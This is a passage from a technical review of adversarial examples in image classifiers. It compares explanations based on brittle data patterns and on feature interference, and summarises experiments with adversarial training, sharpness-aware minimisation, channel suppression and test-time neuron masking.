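They also counted the autoencoder features that were active in each layer. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. Interference would produce such an increase, because the attack pushes many features to move a few. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may also need more features to describe unfamiliar activations, whatever their cause.

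Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the label scores. They used the overlaps between classes in this layer to predict how an attack from one label to another would change the scores of all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

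The high correlation is probably due in part to the set-up, since an attack in two dimensions has few possible directions. Such a narrow layer also greatly lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten.

Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, can have the same effect as a narrow layer. It led a transformer to use fewer of its dimensions, and as the effective number fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. An ordinary ImageNet classifier may also be crowded at its output, since ResNet-18 computes 1,000 label scores from 512 numbers. These experiments cover only the last layer, so they provide little evidence about interference between early filters.

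### Whether both explanations can hold

The explanations are compatible because predictive patterns exist in the training data, while superposition describes how a network stores what it has learned. A faint texture may predict "bird" and also be represented by a direction that overlaps with others. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that determine the label, and brittle in one that doesn't.

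The relabelling experiment can't rule out superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation which works through interference still mixes signals for useful features, so a second network could learn from it. The similarity between copies doesn't distinguish the explanations either. Stevinson and colleagues compared the class overlaps of transformers that differed only in their random start and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Perturbations that exploit overlap should therefore affect a network's copies too, and Crawford and colleagues' score would count them as using features of the data.

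The toy experiments have the opposite gap, because every input in the class-evidence task is genuine evidence and there are no brittle patterns to find. The uncrowded network has no adversarial examples, but it is free of both crowding and brittle patterns, so this result doesn't show that enough room would protect a network trained on photographs.

### Adversarial training and the first filters

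Changing how a network learns is a stronger test than observing a finished one. The standard form of adversarial training dates from 2017. At every training step, the program runs PGD on the current images and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the results:

minimise over the weights:  E[ max over δ of J(x + δ, y) ]

Training a wide ResNet on PGD images lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3% but raised its accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, with a perturbation budget of 8. The same design trained only on FGSM images scored 0.0% against PGD.

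The researchers who introduced this procedure also looked at the filters of a small network for handwritten digits, trained with a budget of 30% of the brightness range. Its first layer had 32 filters, but the robust network used only three, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter no longer looks for a pattern. Its activation is

ReLU(a · x − b)

for a single pixel value x, so it fires only where the pixel is bright enough. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, an attacker who raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 gets no response. A filter with 27 weights lets an attacker add up 27 small changes, but a filter with one weight leaves nothing to add up.

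Thresholding filters may contribute to robustness, but they aren't enough to produce it. When the researchers built the changes they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Thresholding filters also suit digits unusually well, since a digit is almost purely black and white and loses little when a filter ignores faint greys, while a photograph would lose much more.

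Adversarial training may work because it teaches a network to avoid brittle patterns, or because it spreads the network's features further apart. We would expect it to work under either explanation, and it changes so much at once that its success doesn't show which one is right.

### Flatter training and filtered data

More selective changes to training are more informative. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly, without using attacked images. Crawford and colleagues compared it with ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the average, across images, of the smallest perturbation that changed both the attacked network's label and the outputs of its copies. Perturbation sizes are converted to a scale of 0 to 255.

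| Training | Share of bugs, budget 1 | Share of bugs, budget 3 | Smallest shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 3.3 |
| SAM | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.3 |
| Adversarial | – | – | 13.0 |

SAM made bugs much rarer but did not change the shared weakness, while adversarial training made the shared weakness about four times as hard to exploit. If all adversarial examples had the same cause, SAM should have affected both kinds. These results are good evidence for at least two causes, although they don't show whether the shared one is predictive patterns, overlapping features or both.

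SAM offers little practical protection. With a budget of 3, the network trained with SAM classified 7.5% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary one.

Changing only the data is the most direct test of the predictive-pattern explanation. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a new training set. For each original image, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded as it did to the original. The new picture should contain the features that the robust network uses. Any other features come from the unrelated picture and don't predict the label. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was noticeably more robust.

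Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment. With a perturbation budget of 3, the network trained on filtered pictures classified 42.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on ordinary data. With a budget of 8, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

The data therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same, as expected under the predictive-pattern explanation. At a budget of 8, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the filtered-data network scored below 0.1, which is evidence against bugs as the cause of the remaining gap. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned brittle features again. They argue that a dataset can't dictate which features a network uses, because robust features can be combinations of brittle ones.

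### The consistency loss

Some methods act on activations directly. Dong, Su and colleagues, who studied neuron 147, retrained their networks with a consistency loss. It penalises wrong labels, as usual, and also the distance between the activations for a clean image and those for its attacked version. The loss rises if an attack stops a bird neuron from firing on a picture of a bird, or makes it fire on a picture of a car.

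After retraining, the neurons responded more consistently. This shows that their misfiring isn't an unavoidable property of the network's design, since the same design misfires less with different weights. But we can't infer much about why they misfired before, because the network was retrained to make activations more stable, and that would have corrected either of two causes. If neuron 147 had relied on a brittle pattern, retraining would have pushed it towards a sturdier one, and if it had suffered from interference, retraining would have pushed the overlapping features apart.

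### Suppressing channels

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, measured how strongly each channel as a whole responds. They found that adversarial images activate channels more strongly and more evenly than natural images do. For example, if a clean image gives four channels activations of 8, 2, 0 and 0, and its attacked version gives 6, 5, 4 and 3, the total rises from 10 to 18, while the strongest channel's share falls from 80% to 33%.

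Adversarial training corrected the excess strength of channel activations but not their uniformity. Uniform activation alone therefore does not make a network as fragile as one trained normally, though it could account for some of the remaining errors. Interference should make activation more uniform because it slightly changes many features, and any attack that adds weak evidence for several wrong labels at once should do the same.

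Bai and colleagues built small classifiers into the network to make its channels respond less evenly. These classifiers estimate how important each channel is for the label, and the network rescales its channels accordingly. If uneven responses protect a network, this should make it more robust.

The method did not hold up against stronger attacks. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let the attacker target the extra classifiers as well as the final answer. The attacker tried seven weightings of the two and kept the most harmful. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 networks, all adversarially trained, with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

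| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 84.6% | 44.7% | 45.8% |
| With channel suppression | 86.7% | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| With CIFS | 83.9% | 48.7% | 47.5% |

Channel suppression helped against most settings of the attack but failed when the attacker concentrated on the extra classifiers, which decide which channels matter. Fooling them can turn the suppression against the correct label. This failure is evidence against the suppression mechanism, but it leaves open whether uniform activation across channels contributes to wrong answers.

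Yan and colleagues argued that whether a channel supports or opposes the correct label matters more than how evenly the channels activate. In an ordinary network, clean images mainly activate supporting channels, while attacked images amplify opposing ones. After adversarial training, many of the opposing channels, around 150 of the 512 in one example, still responded too strongly to attacked images.

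Their alternative, CIFS, makes a provisional guess partway through the network. It computes how each channel affects the scores of the two most likely labels, then multiplies the channel by a number that is close to zero if the channel's influence is negative. It uses two labels because the correct one is often second when the attack succeeds. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 46.6% without CIFS, 47.2% with CIFS using only the top label, and 51.2% with CIFS using two.

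The benefit is smaller than these figures suggest. Yan and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, when the plain network had begun to overfit. That network's best result was 50.6%, only 0.6 points below the final figure for CIFS, so much of the improvement may come from less overfitting. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rigorously explain why adjusting channels helps.

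A 2023 method, *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling*, rescales each activation separately instead of treating a whole channel alike.

### Masking neurons at test time

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, intervened without any retraining. They first ranked the neurons near the output by importance for each class, for instance by switching off one neuron at a time and measuring how far the score for that class fell. Then they attacked five adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded the average change in activation:

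| Neurons important for | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The correct class | −33% | −48% |
| The wrong class that the network chose | +33% | – |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −4% |
| No class in particular | −0.2% | −12% |

On average, the unsuccessful attacks weakened the correct class's neurons even more than the successful ones did. This fits Xu and colleagues' account, in which an attack promotes a wrong label as well as suppressing the correct one. But the networks differed widely. In successful attacks, the drop for the correct class ranged from 18% to 63%.

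The concentrated rise also differs from the even activation that Bai and colleagues described. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams measured different things and only one rival class counts as "chosen" for each image.

Kulkarni and Weng's defence tries to block the shift. The network first classifies a slightly noisy copy of the image. It then processes the original image again, keeping only the neurons that matter most for the label it has just guessed, usually 50 out of 512 or 640. To test the defence, they ran nine attacks, including some aimed at the first guess, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all nine. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the results were:

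| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 56.1% |
| Noise only | 84.9% | 56.1% |
| Random neurons kept, with noise | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| Important neurons kept, no noise | 85.3% | 56.1% |
| Important neurons kept, with noise | 85.2% | 57.9% |

The gain of 1.8 points is small, but it depends on which neurons the network keeps, since keeping random ones achieved almost nothing. Without the noise, the defence achieved nothing, because an attack that makes the network's first prediction wrong also makes it keep the wrong neurons. On two ImageNet networks, the gain was just under one point. The defence roughly doubles the computing time.

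Random masks also barely changed accuracy on clean images. The evidence for a label must therefore be spread over many neurons, and a small set of them is usually enough to confirm the network's first prediction.

Kulkarni and Weng's results support a causal role for the wrong class's neurons, since silencing them restores the correct prediction for some images, but they can't show how large that role is. The defence helps only when the noisy first guess is right, so when it fails on an image, it may have masked the wrong neurons. To measure the full effect, one could keep only the neurons for the true label, which an experimenter knows but a defender doesn't, and compare the result with keeping the same number of neurons for a random label. The random-label comparison is needed because choosing the mask by the true label could itself reveal the answer to the network.
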